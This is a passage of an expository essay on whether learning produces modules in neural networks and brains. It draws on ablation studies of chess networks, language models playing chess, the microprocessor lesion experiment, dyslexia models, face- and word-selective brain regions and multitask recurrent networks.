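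Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, ablated each of the network's 128 attention heads in turn, at every rating setting from 700 to 2500. The positions featured forks, in which one piece attacks the king and queen at once. As the rating rose, the effects of ablation shifted towards later layers. The shift was largest for knight forks, averaging 0.88 of a layer, compared with about 0.5 for the other pieces tested.

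One head in an early layer contributed about the same amount at every rating and for all four kinds of forking piece. Two later heads became four to eight times as important for knight forks as the rating rose, and at a rating of 2500 they accounted for 30% of the total effect. At least one of them closely follows the geometry of the knight's move. Expert play here seems to use specialised heads in addition to the general-purpose one.

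This fits the idea that modules form with practice but doesn't test it, because Maia-3 learned to imitate players of all levels during the same training rather than progressing from beginner to expert. Human players might improve in a quite different way. Litman also found that quiet moves and even blunders shift towards later layers as the rating rises, so part of the effect is unrelated to expert tactics.

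### When look-ahead finds the move and the network plays another

Even when one part of a system does a job, the whole system may not act on the result. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela would play if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which the correct move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not at the last. The same filters gave 23,601 solved puzzles.

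Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on these positions and found that look-ahead was working much as usual. The landing square of the third move still had an outsized effect, and a probe could still read the move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. These results count against the obvious explanation that look-ahead fails in these positions and the earlier layers were right only by chance.

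The change came in the last few layers, which increasingly favour safe play. Most of the forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network played a quiet move instead. To test whether caution was the cause, Sandmann and colleagues altered the activity in the second-to-last layer to give the opponent's threats less weight. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The same change had a smaller effect on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, with 519 more solved and 129 lost.

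The preference for safety usually helps, but it leads to mistakes in positions where the right move looks reckless. The steering experiment makes caution a likely cause, but it doesn't identify the neurons that implement it. Steering also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it does more than restore correct moves that had been overridden.

This somewhat resembles the Müller-Lyer illusion, since Leela's look-ahead keeps producing its answer while another part of the system overrides it. But information in Leela's network flows only from earlier layers to later ones, so an early computation can't use the result of a later one. Encapsulation is more surprising in humans, when what a person knows doesn't affect what they perceive, because signals in the brain run in both directions.

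### Language models at the board

A general language model is a better test of Fodor's example than Leela, because chess is a tiny part of what it learns and nobody reserved any of the model for chess. If training still produces a separate chess mechanism, then general learning can create something Fodor thought nobody would want to postulate.

Estimates of how well these models play vary widely between tests. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, estimated the rating of OpenAI's o3, at a low reasoning setting, at 758. Chessdom (2025), a chess news site, reported an estimate of 1686 for o3 from a tournament run by the data-science platform Kaggle. The two tests used different opponents and rules, so these ratings aren't directly comparable. In April 2026, Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, listed Gemini 3.1 Pro as the leader of another table with 1869. That would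 be a good club player's rating if the scale matched human ratings, but it is still far below Leela's. Newer models may do better.

When Kolasani and colleagues had language models play chess against an opponent that moved at random, models trained to reason step by step before answering won 45% of their games on average, and the others won under 1%. This gap exaggerates the difference in chess skill, because the models without such training lost most of their games by failing to follow the instructions for making a move. The result is therefore weaker evidence that chess draws on general reasoning than it first appears.

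Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested large language models on chess positions that varied in familiarity. They used 500 positions of each of three kinds. The familiar ones had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. For the second kind, they played ten random legal moves for each side from the starting position and discarded any resulting position that was in the database. For the third, they placed the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares, producing positions that would hardly ever arise in a real game.

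The table gives the share of illegal moves and the average loss per move, in hundredths of a pawn, for two models at their lowest reasoning settings. An illegal move counts as a loss of 1,000.

| Positions | Gemini 3 Flash: illegal | Gemini 3 Flash: loss | Claude Opus 4.6: illegal | Claude Opus 4.6: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.2% | 14 | 2.2% | 35 |
| After random moves | 8.2% | 207 | 17.0% | 434 |
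| Pieces placed at random | 51.6% | 729 | 72.0% | 830 |

Illegal moves are the most informative result, because pieces move the same way in every position. A player who had fully learned the rules would have no reason to break them more often in strange positions. Claude's figures are weaker evidence, because nearly half of its illegal moves were answers in faulty notation. This problem hardly affects Gemini's figures.

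The loss figures are harder to interpret because random positions are full of undefended pieces, so a poor move leads to a larger loss. Leela never made an illegal move, but its average loss still rose about fourteenfold, from 4 to 54, between its best and worst kinds of position. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning played far worse throughout, but its loss rose by a similar proportion, about sixteenfold, so some of the increase must come from the positions themselves.

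More reasoning helped GPT-5 on every kind of position. A moderate reasoning setting cut its average loss by 77% on familiar positions and by 65% on the random ones, where it still lost about three pawns' worth per move. It also wrote about five times as much on the random positions.

### Weak transfer and separate mechanisms

This brittleness may arise because the model learned patterns that hold only on ordinary boards. It could store those patterns in the same neurons it uses for everything else, so the brittleness does not show that chess has its own mechanism, separate from the model's general intelligence.

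Networks that play only chess also have trouble carrying their skill over to a slightly different game. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) describes a transformer that plays standard chess at grandmaster level but struggles at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start.

Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained small chess-only networks and found an even larger gap. A network trained on puzzles chose the right move in 82% of positions from checkmate puzzles, while one trained on games between chess engines did so in 2%. The second network also produced a legal move only 28% of the time. The puzzle network saw over 13 million positions and the other about 55,000, so the comparison isn't a clean test of transfer. Still, it shows that a chess-only network can be as unreliable at following the rules as a general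 one.

Brittle play is therefore about as likely with a separate chess mechanism as without one, which puts the likelihood ratio close to 1.

Queen, a model built at Princeton, is a language model with a chess module that engineers added deliberately. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) describes how they connected a Leela network to an ordinary language model, which learned to turn the network's representation of the board into a move and an explanation. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports a rating of 2697 for Queen. Without the Leela network, the rating fell to 514, and the language model lost all 32 of its games.

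No study seems to have found a part specific to chess in a language model that learned the game during its general training. *A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling* (2026) comes closest. It used 737 probes to read the state of the chessboard from the activity of two general models, Qwen and Mistral, without any extra training on chess. The models evidently represent where the pieces are. But choosing a move requires more than that, and the probes don't show which parts of the models produce this information or whether those parts do anything else.

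The missing experiment is to find the neurons or subspaces that a general model needs for chess, and then test for a double dissociation between chess and skills such as draughts, route-planning and arithmetic. The test positions should include unfamiliar ones, because a part that stores only common openings could look like a chess module on ordinary boards. If ablating the model's chess parts did not worsen its play, the experimenters would still need to check for spare copies like those Lin and colleagues found in Leela.

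## Selective damage in a microprocessor and in a reading network

A double dissociation between chess and other skills would be the kind of evidence Fodor preferred, because it wouldn't depend on how peculiar a problem chess is. But selective damage can also lead researchers to infer modules that don't exist. The clearest examples come from systems they already understand, where they can check the inference against how the system works.

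### Three games on one chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, used the methods of brain research to study the MOS 6502, a chip that ran early home computers such as the Apple I. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, or tiny electrical switches, connect. The resulting simulation tracks the state of every transistor and can run the original software.

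Jonas and Kording chose three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each as a behaviour of the chip, much as a neuroscientist might treat reaching or reading. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. (The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games properly.)

| Effect of removing one transistor | Number of transistors | Share |
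|---|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 | 45% |
| One or two games fail | 385 | 11% |
| All three games fail | 1,560 | 44% |

Some of those 385 transistors stopped only one game when disabled. If disabling one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and disabling another stops only Space Invaders, the two results form a double dissociation, and an experimenter who knew nothing about computers might conclude that the chip has a part for each game.

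The microprocessor has no parts specific to one game. Its transistors belong to simple devices such as adders, which take two binary digits and output their sum and a digit to carry. Suppose a transistor matters only for one rarely used instruction, and Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that uses this instruction while starting. Removing the transistor would stop Donkey Kong and neither of the other games. But it would also stop a payroll program that used the same instruction, so the transistor is no more specific to Donkey Kong than to payroll.

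Testing more games would expose some of these mistakes. Each added game can only shrink the set of transistors that seem exclusive to Donkey Kong or leave it unchanged, and a set based on three games is bound to include some transistors that testing more games would rule out.

The chip does have modules, including an arithmetic unit, a set of registers that hold numbers, and a decoder that interprets instructions. They divide the work by operation, and every game uses many operations, so comparing games is a poor way to find the modules. Jonas and Kording suggest that damaging the chip would have been more informative if they could have made it repeat a single operation, such as the same sum at every step.

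Only the program, which the chip reads from memory, is specific to Donkey Kong. The chip is therefore like Fodor's general cow-recogniser. A trained network doesn't separate program from processor, so a part dedicated to one task is more plausible in a network than on the chip. The experiment shows that inferring a dedicated part from selective damage can fail badly, but it doesn't show how often this inference fails in networks.

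### Concrete and abstract words

Brain damage sometimes leaves different patients with opposite reading problems. *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005) describes two patients, PW and CAV. PW could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones, while CAV could read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones. A natural explanation is that the brain has separate mechanisms for the two kinds of word, and that each patient had lost a different one.

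Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep dyslexia*, trained a network that shows a similar pattern without separate machinery. It learned 40 words in pairs, each made up of a concrete word and an abstract word that differ by one letter, such as "flea" and "plea". The network represents a word's meaning by switching on some of 98 features, such as "has legs" or "relates to money". Concrete words have 18.2 features on average, and abstract words have 4.7. Plaut and Shallice chose this difference because people can generally say more about a rose than about a phase, whose meaning depends heavily on what it is a phase of.

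In the network's direct route, a word's letters activate ten intermediate units, which activate the features. The features also activate ten "clean-up" units, which send signals back to the features. Repeating this loop several times pulls a slightly wrong set of features towards the nearest meaning the network has learned. The second half of the network then turns the meaning into a pronunciation. Every word, concrete or abstract, passes through the same units.

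After training, the network read all 40 words correctly. Plaut and Shallice then removed a random share of the connections at one place and tested it again. They repeated this with 50 random selections for each place and amount of damage. The table gives the averages for three of these conditions.

| Connections removed | Concrete words read correctly | Abstract words read correctly |
|---|---|---|
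| 20% of those from letters to intermediate units | 52.7% | 25.4% |
| 20% of those from features to clean-up units | 78.9% | 78.8% |
| 70% of those from features to clean-up units | 28.4% | 42.7% |

Damage to the direct route harmed abstract words more, as in patient PW, while severe damage to the clean-up loop harmed concrete words more, as in patient CAV. Mild damage to the loop affected both kinds of word equally, so testing only mild damage would have missed the greater harm to concrete words.

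Plaut and Shallice explain this by the number of features each word activates. A concrete word activates many features, which drive the clean-up units strongly, so the loop can repair errors left by a damaged direct route. An abstract word activates too few features to get much help from the loop, so it has to rely on the direct route and loses less when the loop is badly damaged. The activity of the clean-up units supports this account, since they were mostly close to fully on or off for concrete words and nearer halfway for abstract ones. However, Plaut and Shallice also predicted that before clean-up the network would have organised abstract words by meaning better than concrete words, and they found the opposite.

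The dissociation is also weak. Severe damage to the loop lowered performance on concrete words by 71.6 points, but also lowered it on abstract words by 57.3. On the scale that Saha and colleagues use, where 1 is a perfect double dissociation, the first and last rows of the table give only 0.14.

Neither route is specialized for concreteness itself. The clean-up loop helps words with many features, so an abstract word with 18 features would presumably behave like a concrete one. Bullinaria accepts the result and argues that the only disagreement is whether to call the two damaged places modules. They are not modules in the sense used here, because damaging either one substantially impairs the reading of both concrete and abstract words.

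### Luck, severity and size

Damage to a single part can also produce opposite deficits by chance. Suppose that random damage harms concrete and abstract words equally on average, but the gap between the two scores is normally distributed across cases, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Among 100 damaged networks, about two would read concrete words at least 20 points better than abstract words, and about two would show the reverse. Someone who saw only those four would find a striking double dissociation in a system with no division. Juola and Plunkett's *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (2000) makes this argument using a network with a single route. This mistake is more likely with patients, because the ones with the clearest dissociations become the best known.

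Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, report that Plaut returned to the reading network in 1995 and found that damage at either place could produce either deficit, although damage at each place tended to produce a particular one. They built a simpler version in which letters connect directly to features and features connect to one another. They trained ten networks, made ten copies of each, and damaged all 100 copies at random.

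Removing connections from letters to features usually impaired the reading of abstract words more than concrete ones. But at every level of damage, from 10% to 80% of the connections, some copies of the network were worse on concrete words. Removing connections among the features nearly always impaired concrete words more. Malharin and colleagues counted any difference between the two kinds of word, however small, towards a double dissociation, which is a lenient criterion. The averages are more informative, and they suggest that general learning had divided the work unevenly between the two sets of connections.

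Opposite deficits can also arise when two cases differ only in the amount of damage. For example, a system might score 50% on task A and 80% on task B after mild damage, but 40% on A and 20% on B after severe damage. The mildly damaged system is better at B and the severely damaged one is better at A, even though both tasks depend on the same part.

Bullinaria calls this a resource artefact, which can be recognised because one case does better on both tasks, as the mildly damaged system does in the example. In a convincing double dissociation, each case does better than the other on one task. Plaut and Shallice's result meets this standard, since the network with damage to the direct route was better on concrete words (52.7% against 28.4%) and worse on abstract words (25.4% against 42.7%). The human patients' results also meet it.

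Very small networks are another source of error, because one unit can matter so much that it acts as a module, and removing it can produce a dissociation in either direction. Bullinaria reports that such double dissociations become single ones as networks grow, and that avoiding them can take tens or hundreds of times the minimum number of units the task requires. Plaut and Shallice's network had only ten clean-up units, but their result is unlikely to be an accident of a few units, because they averaged over many random selections, got similar results from a second network with a different design, and could explain the pattern.

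### What selective damage supports

A double dissociation that survives these checks is evidence that two tasks do not depend on the same parts to the same degree. It doesn't establish that either part is dedicated to its task. For that, damaging the part would also have to leave nearly every other task unaffected.

Chater argues that no general rule leads from dissociations to modules, but that a single dissociation can count against a class of models if none of them can reproduce it. The patient WB could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. Bullinaria's models, which turn letters into sounds by a single route, can lose irregular words such as "pint" when damaged, but they don't reproduce WB's problem. WB's case is therefore evidence against single-route models of this kind.

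The traditional inference is stronger than this. According to *Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks*, researchers assumed that the mind consists of discrete components and that damage sometimes affects one while sparing the rest. Given both assumptions, patterns of damage can reveal what the components are. But the inference cannot establish that a system has discrete components, because that is its first assumption.

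It seems better to treat a double dissociation as ordinary evidence, whose strength depends on how often it would appear without a module. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experimenters find a double dissociation in 80% of systems with the relevant modules and, because they can pick their best cases, in 40% of systems without them. The likelihood ratio is 2, so finding one raises the probability that a system has the modules from 20% to only 33%. If better controls cut the 40% to 8%, the ratio becomes 10 and the probability rises from 20% to 71%.

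One such control is random damage of the same size, as in Li and Subramani's experiments. Repeating it many times shows how much the results vary by chance. The experimenter also needs to report all the cases, including the uninteresting ones.

Damaging many places also shows whether an effect is specific to the chosen part or appears almost anywhere. Plaut and Shallice damaged five sets of connections. Even after they removed 70% of the connections from the features back to the intermediate units, the network could read about 67% of both concrete and abstract words, so the difference between the two kinds of word depends on where the damage is.

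Testing several tasks in each domain guards against mistaking an incidental difference between the domains for the one that matters. Testing the reading network on abstract words with many features and concrete words with few would separate the effect of concreteness from that of the number of features. For chess, an experimenter might test openings, endgames and checkmate puzzles, along with several other games. A part that matters only for checkmate puzzles, or equally for chess and draughts, isn't a chess module.

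All of these controls are incomplete without an account of what the damaged part computes. McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, discuss a network that forms the past tenses of verbs. Deleting connections mainly harms exceptions such as "went", while a hearing problem that makes regular endings harder to perceive mainly harms regular verbs such as "walked". Because the hearing problem affects the network's input, the difference in scores need not mean that the network has two modules for verbs.

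Researchers can correctly locate a part without learning how it works. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a parable about research methods, a neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers that someone has hit with a hammer. The ones with a faulty display all have damage to the video card, so she rightly concludes that the card is necessary for the display, but she still doesn't know how it works. An account of what a part computes can also be tested on new tasks. Someone who believes that a transistor serves only Donkey Kong will expect every other program to run without it, but knowing that it belongs to an adder makes it possible to predict which ones will fail.

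## Faces, written words and Pokémon in visual systems

Fodor suggested that vision might contain separate mechanisms, including one for recognizing faces. Neuroscientists have since found small regions of the human brain that each respond most strongly to one category, such as faces, places, bodies or written words. The region for written words seems to come from learning, since people have been writing for only about 5,000 years and adults who never learned to read lack it. This fits poorly with Fodor's doubt that learning would build much structure specific to one kind of task.

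### The dispute over the fusiform face area

The best known of these regions is the fusiform face area, which Nancy Kanwisher and her colleagues named in 1997. It also responds more strongly to a full chessboard in chess experts than in novices. Two explanations of the region have competed since it was named, as *Is increased activation in the fusiform face area to Greebles* recounts. Kanwisher thinks it is specific to faces. Isabel Gauthier and Michael Tarr think it handles any fine discrimination that a person has practised enough, such as telling apart faces, birds or cars. In their view, it responds most to faces because nearly everyone practises on them every day.

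Gauthier's early evidence came from Greebles, a family of invented objects that volunteers learned to tell apart. The face area responded to Greebles in trained volunteers, and to cars and birds in people who were experts on them. Critics objected that Greebles look rather like faces. *Toward a unified model of face and object recognition* describes later experiments suggesting that the objects' face-like features had caused the response.

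Wong, Palmeri and colleagues (2009), in *Beyond Shape*, avoided much of this objection by training two groups of volunteers on the same invented objects, called Ziggerins. One group learned to recognise individual Ziggerins and the other learned to sort them into broad kinds. Activity in part of the right fusiform gyrus, the fold of the brain that contains the face area, rose after the training on individuals. Both groups saw the same shapes, so a resemblance to faces can't by itself explain why the kind of training mattered. However, the part that became more active was not necessarily the face area itself.

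Kanwisher's side has the better evidence from brain damage. Some people lose the ability to recognise faces after an injury but can still recognise most objects. A defender of the expertise view can reply that telling a cup from a shoe is easy, so these people may have lost fine discrimination in general. Miao and Dobs (2025), in *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization*, cite a patient who had trouble with objects and reading but recognised faces normally. This patient is harder to explain in terms of expertise, because reading is one of the most practised visual skills.

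Other evidence for expertise has proved unreliable. People are much worse at recognising faces upside down, and this inversion effect is usually weaker for other things. Diamond and Carey found a similar effect in dog experts looking at dogs, but according to *Beyond perceptual expertise*, Robbins and McKone could not replicate it.

Kanwisher, Gupta and Dobs (2023) raise a further objection in *CNNs reveal the computational implausibility of the expertise hypothesis*. They found that a network trained to recognise objects in general was a better starting point for learning fine discriminations than a network trained on faces. If brains are similar, someone becoming a car expert would do better to use general object-recognition mechanisms than the face area. This makes the expertise view less plausible but doesn't rule it out, because brains may not do what is most efficient.

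Finer brain scans haven't settled the matter. *Toward a unified model of face and object recognition* describes scans at one-cubic-millimetre resolution that again linked the area to expertise. It also describes other work suggesting that the area contains several patches with different preferences. If so, each side could be right about some of the patches.

The region could also prefer faces without being tuned to faces as such. Khosla and Wehbe (2026), in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, trained a network from scratch to predict activity in the face area from photographs, leaving out every photograph that contained a person. Even so, 1,935 of its output units, each of which predicts the activity of a tiny volume of brain, responded best to heads, compared with 2,192 when people were included. The units trained without people outlined heads less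 accurately, but the preference remained even when Khosla and Wehbe also removed animals. They conclude that the face area responds to general visual patterns that happen to be typical of faces.

Gauthier thinks the face area is like the adder in the microprocessor, a part defined by its operation and used in many tasks. Kanwisher thinks it serves a single domain, faces. Learning could produce either kind of part, so resolving this dispute would not settle whether a face region has to be inborn.

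### A region for reading

Literate adults have a brain region specialised for strings of letters, the *visual word form area*, in roughly the same place from person to person. They have it even though writing is too recent for natural selection to have produced a reading mechanism.

Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018), in *The emergence of the visual word form*, scanned ten six-year-olds six or seven times each, before and during their first year of school, while the children looked at words, tools, houses, faces and other pictures. As the children learned which letters go with which sounds, a response to words emerged at the usual site. The tissue that began responding to words had previously responded weakly to tools, and it continued to do so. This looks like a mixture of the process Barrett and Kurzban describe and the one Anderson describes, because practice produced a specialised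 response in tissue that also kept its earlier one.

The region also varies with reading skill across children. Kubota, Joo and colleagues (2018), in *Word selectivity in high-level visual cortex and reading skill*, found that only skilled readers had a region that responded more to words than to objects. *Small or absent Visual Word Form Area is a trait of dyslexia* reports that the word area is often small or missing in people with dyslexia. Neither comparison shows whether reading builds the region or a well-placed region makes reading easier. The repeated scans of the same children are better evidence that learning comes first, though they covered only ten children.

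### Pokémon, and two meanings of "eccentricity"

Pokémon are an even more arbitrary domain. Gomez, Barnett and Grill-Spector (2019), in *Extensive childhood experience with Pokémon suggests eccentricity drives organization of visual cortex*, scanned adults who had spent much of their childhood playing the Pokémon video game. According to Stanford, Gomez found 11 such people, including himself and Barnett.

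"Eccentricity" in the title is the vision scientists' term for distance from the centre of gaze, and is unrelated to Fodor's use of "eccentric". The word you are reading now has an eccentricity close to zero. Pokémon also had low visual eccentricity, because the children played on a tiny screen and looked straight at it. They are very eccentric in Fodor's sense, since knowing one character from another is of little use outside the game.

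Visual eccentricity, the distance from the centre of gaze, may determine where in the brain responses to a category develop. Part of the visual system deals mainly with the centre of gaze and part with the periphery. People look straight at faces, while a landscape or a room fills the whole view, and face regions lie in the central part and place regions in the peripheral part. The theory therefore predicted that responses to Pokémon would appear in tissue that favours central vision. Gomez and colleagues found distinct responses to Pokémon that were consistent across players, and the part of the visual field in which players had seen the characters as children predicted where those responses lay.

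Even so, it would be a stretch to speak of a Pokémon module. The responses were distributed, and they show only selectivity.

Eccentricity also doesn't fully explain where regions form. *An Eccentricity Gradient Reversal across High-Level Visual Cortex* (Daniel-Hertz, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that a limb region next to the face regions favours the periphery, even though it lies in tissue researchers had thought favoured the centre. Monkeys trained early in life on three sets of shapes, all seen at the same eccentricity, developed three separate patches, so the shapes probably matter too.

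*A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* sensibly proposes that experience causes a patch to form, while the brain's existing layout limits where it can form. Young monkeys that learned to tell human symbols apart developed patches for the symbols in predictable places. The inborn layout therefore contributes to the word area and the Pokémon responses, but it isn't a mechanism for words or Pokémon.

### A network that divided itself

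A child's brain has a great deal of structure before the child first sees a letter, whereas an artificial network can start with random weights. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, used this to test whether a network would develop separate machinery for faces without having it built in. They trained one network to recognise faces, one to recognise objects, and one to do both. The face and object networks each did poorly on the other's task.

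To find out whether the third network used the same parts for both tasks, they removed some of its filters (groups of neurons that look for the same pattern at different places in the image) and measured how much worse it did on each task. The network had learned to recognize 1,714 people and 423 kinds of object. Miao and Dobs, who later worked with the same network, report the results for its last layer of filters. Removing the fifth of the filters that mattered most for faces cut the network's accuracy on faces from 92.5% to about 30%. Removing the fifth that mattered most for objects cut its accuracy on objects from 52% to 21%.

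The experimenters picked the filters whose removal did the most harm, so the large drops in accuracy are unsurprising. Each group's much smaller effect on the other task is more informative, because it shows that the network had separated faces from objects. "We didn't build anything face-ish into our network," Kanwisher told MIT News. The separation was mainly in the later layers, after a stretch of shared processing.

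That is true of the network but less true of its training. About four-fifths of the labels Dobs and colleagues gave it were for individual people. Their experiment shows that a network trained to recognise both faces and objects will separate them without being told which filters to use. It leaves open whether a network not trained on both tasks would also separate them.

Miao and Dobs permanently switched off the face filters in the last layer and trained the network further on both tasks. Its accuracy on faces recovered fully, so those particular filters weren't essential, much as infants with left-hemisphere injuries still acquire language. The network doesn't seem to have reused the object filters for faces, since removing them afterwards harmed object recognition about as much as before. Miao and Dobs didn't identify the filters that replaced the lost ones, so the recovered network might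 have a new group of face filters or might spread face recognition more widely.

### Specialised units without labels

*Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, by Jacob Prince, George Alvarez and Talia Konkle, describes the vision network that formed face and scene units without category labels. They trained it on 1.2 million photographs, then showed it the pictures neuroscientists use to locate the face area and neighbouring regions in brain scans. In one late layer, 35.7% of the units responded selectively to faces, bodies, scenes or words.

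In a network with random weights, only 14.6% of units were of this kind, and their preferences were weaker and didn't carry over to a second set of pictures. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (2021) had reported face-selective units in networks that had learned nothing, which suggested that face detection could be inborn. But when Dipani and Ratan Murty applied a strict threshold to 20 untrained networks in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* (2026), none of the networks met it. With a looser threshold, they too found selective units, but the units' preferences often failed on new pictures, so robust preferences seem to need training.

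Prince and colleagues also tested whether the specialised units affected classification. The network had not learned category names, so they first trained a simple readout to sort its output into 1,000 categories, then silenced one group of units at a time. Silencing the face units lowered accuracy on the ten worst-affected categories by 53.2 percentage points, while silencing the scene units raised accuracy on those same categories by 2.4 points. Silencing random groups of the same size produced no such pattern, so the result passes the control that Li and Subramani recommend.

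The ten categories included several breeds of dog and objects that often appear with people, such as seat belts and cradles. Faces were not among them because the photographs had no face category. Silencing the word units harmed the recognition of insects, perhaps because letters and insects both consist of thin lines. So the name "face unit" describes the pictures used to find a unit better than it describes what the unit does. The experiment can't show whether dog breeds were among the ten because telling them apart requires the kind of fine discrimination that Gauthier has in mind, or because dogs have faces.

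*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) tests faces directly in a network whose units are arranged on a sheet, a little like neurons on the surface of the brain. Suppressing the most face-selective tenth of the units in the network's visual part impaired face recognition. Pushing 15% of the face units towards "face" made the model report a face for nearly every picture. The second result is useful because suppression alone can't show whether the units represent faces or merely supply something face recognition needs.

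### Whether brains do it the same way

These experiments show that specialised parts can form without a built-in face mechanism, but not that the brain's face area forms this way. Two papers from 2026 reach rather different conclusions about how similar the results are.

*Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex* (Janini and Cichy, 2026) compared brain responses from 32 people with the responses of eight networks trained without labels, using 40 types of picture. Average responses in the networks' face units correlated at 0.73 with those in the brain's face area, and the corresponding correlation for scenes was 0.93. The face units shared the face area's preferences for round shapes over boxy ones, for animals over objects, and for objects that look like faces, such as some electrical sockets. But unlike the face area, they didn't consistently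 prefer cartoon faces or isolated eyes to ordinary objects.

Dipani and Ratan Murty used a harder test, comparing responses to 515 individual photographs. Responses in different people's face areas typically had a correlation of 0.98 after correction for noise. The best of 35 trained networks fell 0.32 short of that. The human body area typically resembled the human face area more than the networks' face units did. These units also exaggerated the difference between human and animal faces.

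The two results are compatible, because averaging over a type of picture hides differences in the responses to individual pictures. Dipani and Ratan Murty's test is the better guide to whether the units and brain regions are alike, and on current evidence they are only broadly similar. Calling both "face-selective" makes them sound more similar than they are, because very different patterns of response can all be stronger for faces on average.

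Even a perfect match between a network's responses and the brain's would not show that they developed in the same way. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* treats visual experience as necessary for face regions to develop. But *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind* reports that this area responded to faces converted into sound in people blind from early in life. Learning from photographs can't explain that response. It might reflect inborn connections or the training in which the volunteers learned to interpret the sounds.

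### Why faces separate more than some other categories

Dobs and colleagues found that other visual categories also separated from objects, but to varying degrees. One likely reason is that some pairs of tasks can share more filters than others. As an invented example, suppose a layer has 100 filters and each of two tasks needs 60. If the tasks can share 40, then 80 filters are enough for both, and removing a shared filter harms both. If they can share only 5, they need 115, which is more than the layer has, so they compete for filters and nearly every filter ends up serving only one task.

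Faces seem to be close to the second case. All faces have the same parts in the same arrangement, so recognising a person depends on small differences that are useless for telling a chair from a bicycle. If the two tasks need different features, we would expect the object network to do poorly on faces and the face network to do poorly on objects, as they do. General object features help more than face features in learning to distinguish cars, so there is less reason for a face part to handle cars as well.

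This gives Fodor's inference some support, since a task that needs special features appears more likely to get its own part of the network. But it also means that a domain's eccentricity depends on what else the network learns. Face processing might separate far less in a network whose other task was telling monkeys apart.

The amount and kind of training matter too. Setting filters aside for faces was much more useful for the network with 1,714 people to recognise than it would have been with 17. *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization* (2026) reports that training on more people, and on more pictures of each person, strengthened a network's inversion effect. The advantage isn't specific to upright faces, since earlier networks trained on upside-down faces became better at upside-down faces. A fair comparison between faces and cars would therefore need equal numbers of individuals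 and pictures, and cars that resemble one another as closely as faces do.

A network trained only on faces, however, matches the human face area less well than one trained on many kinds of things. Prince and colleagues trained a network to distinguish 3,372 people and used it to predict the area's responses to ordinary photographs. Its predictions correlated with the real responses at 0.32, compared with 0.58 for the face units of the network trained without labels on images of a thousand kinds of things. The features that best match the face area came from learning to distinguish faces from everything else as well as from one another.

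## Recurrent networks trained on many small tasks

A network trained on twenty related tasks can divide up the work in many more ways than one trained only to recognise faces and objects. It might use a separate part for each task, or for each step that several tasks share. Researchers have studied which of these happens in small recurrent networks, using simple tasks whose steps are easy to list.

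### Twenty tasks in one network

A *recurrent network* feeds its own activity back into itself. The reading network that Plaut and Shallice damaged had a loop of this kind between its features and its clean-up units. In the networks described here, any neuron can send signals to any other, and activity changes in short steps of simulated time:

new activity = 0.8 × old activity + 0.2 × f(signals from all neurons + outside input + noise)

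The activation function f turns the sum of a neuron's inputs into an output. The part of a neuron's activity carried over from one step to the next fades to about a tenth within ten steps, or a fifth of a second. To store information for longer, the network has to learn connections that keep a pattern of activity going.

*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) builds on a 2019 experiment in which Yang and colleagues trained one network of 256 neurons on 20 tasks like those neuroscientists give to monkeys. In each trial, the network receives one or two stimuli, each with a direction and a strength, and has to answer with a direction. In the simplest task, it reports the direction of the stimulus. In the reversal task, it reports the opposite direction, and in the comparison task, the direction of the stronger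 of two stimuli. Other tasks add a delay or a second "sense", such as colour alongside motion.

Yang and colleagues mixed the tasks at random during training and let every connection change, so no neuron was assigned to a task in advance. But the network also received a separate input identifying the current task, which a language model doesn't get when the text changes from a recipe to a chess game.

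To see which neurons each task used, they ran the trained network on many stimuli and measured how much each neuron's activity varied. A neuron whose output is the same for every stimulus in a task carries no information about the stimulus. For two tasks A and B, they compared the variances:

preference = (variance in A − variance in B) / (variance in A + variance in B)

A neuron with variances of 0.09 in A and 0.01 in B (invented numbers) scores 0.08/0.10 = 0.8. The scale runs from 1, for a neuron that varies only in A, to −1, for one that varies only in B. The score measures selectivity, so it can't show that a task depends on the neuron.

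The neurons fell into about 15 clusters, each active in a different set of tasks. Yang and colleagues then silenced the clusters one at a time and found that one mattered mainly for reversal tasks. Another was active in comparison tasks with and without a delay, which suggests that the network used the same neurons for both.

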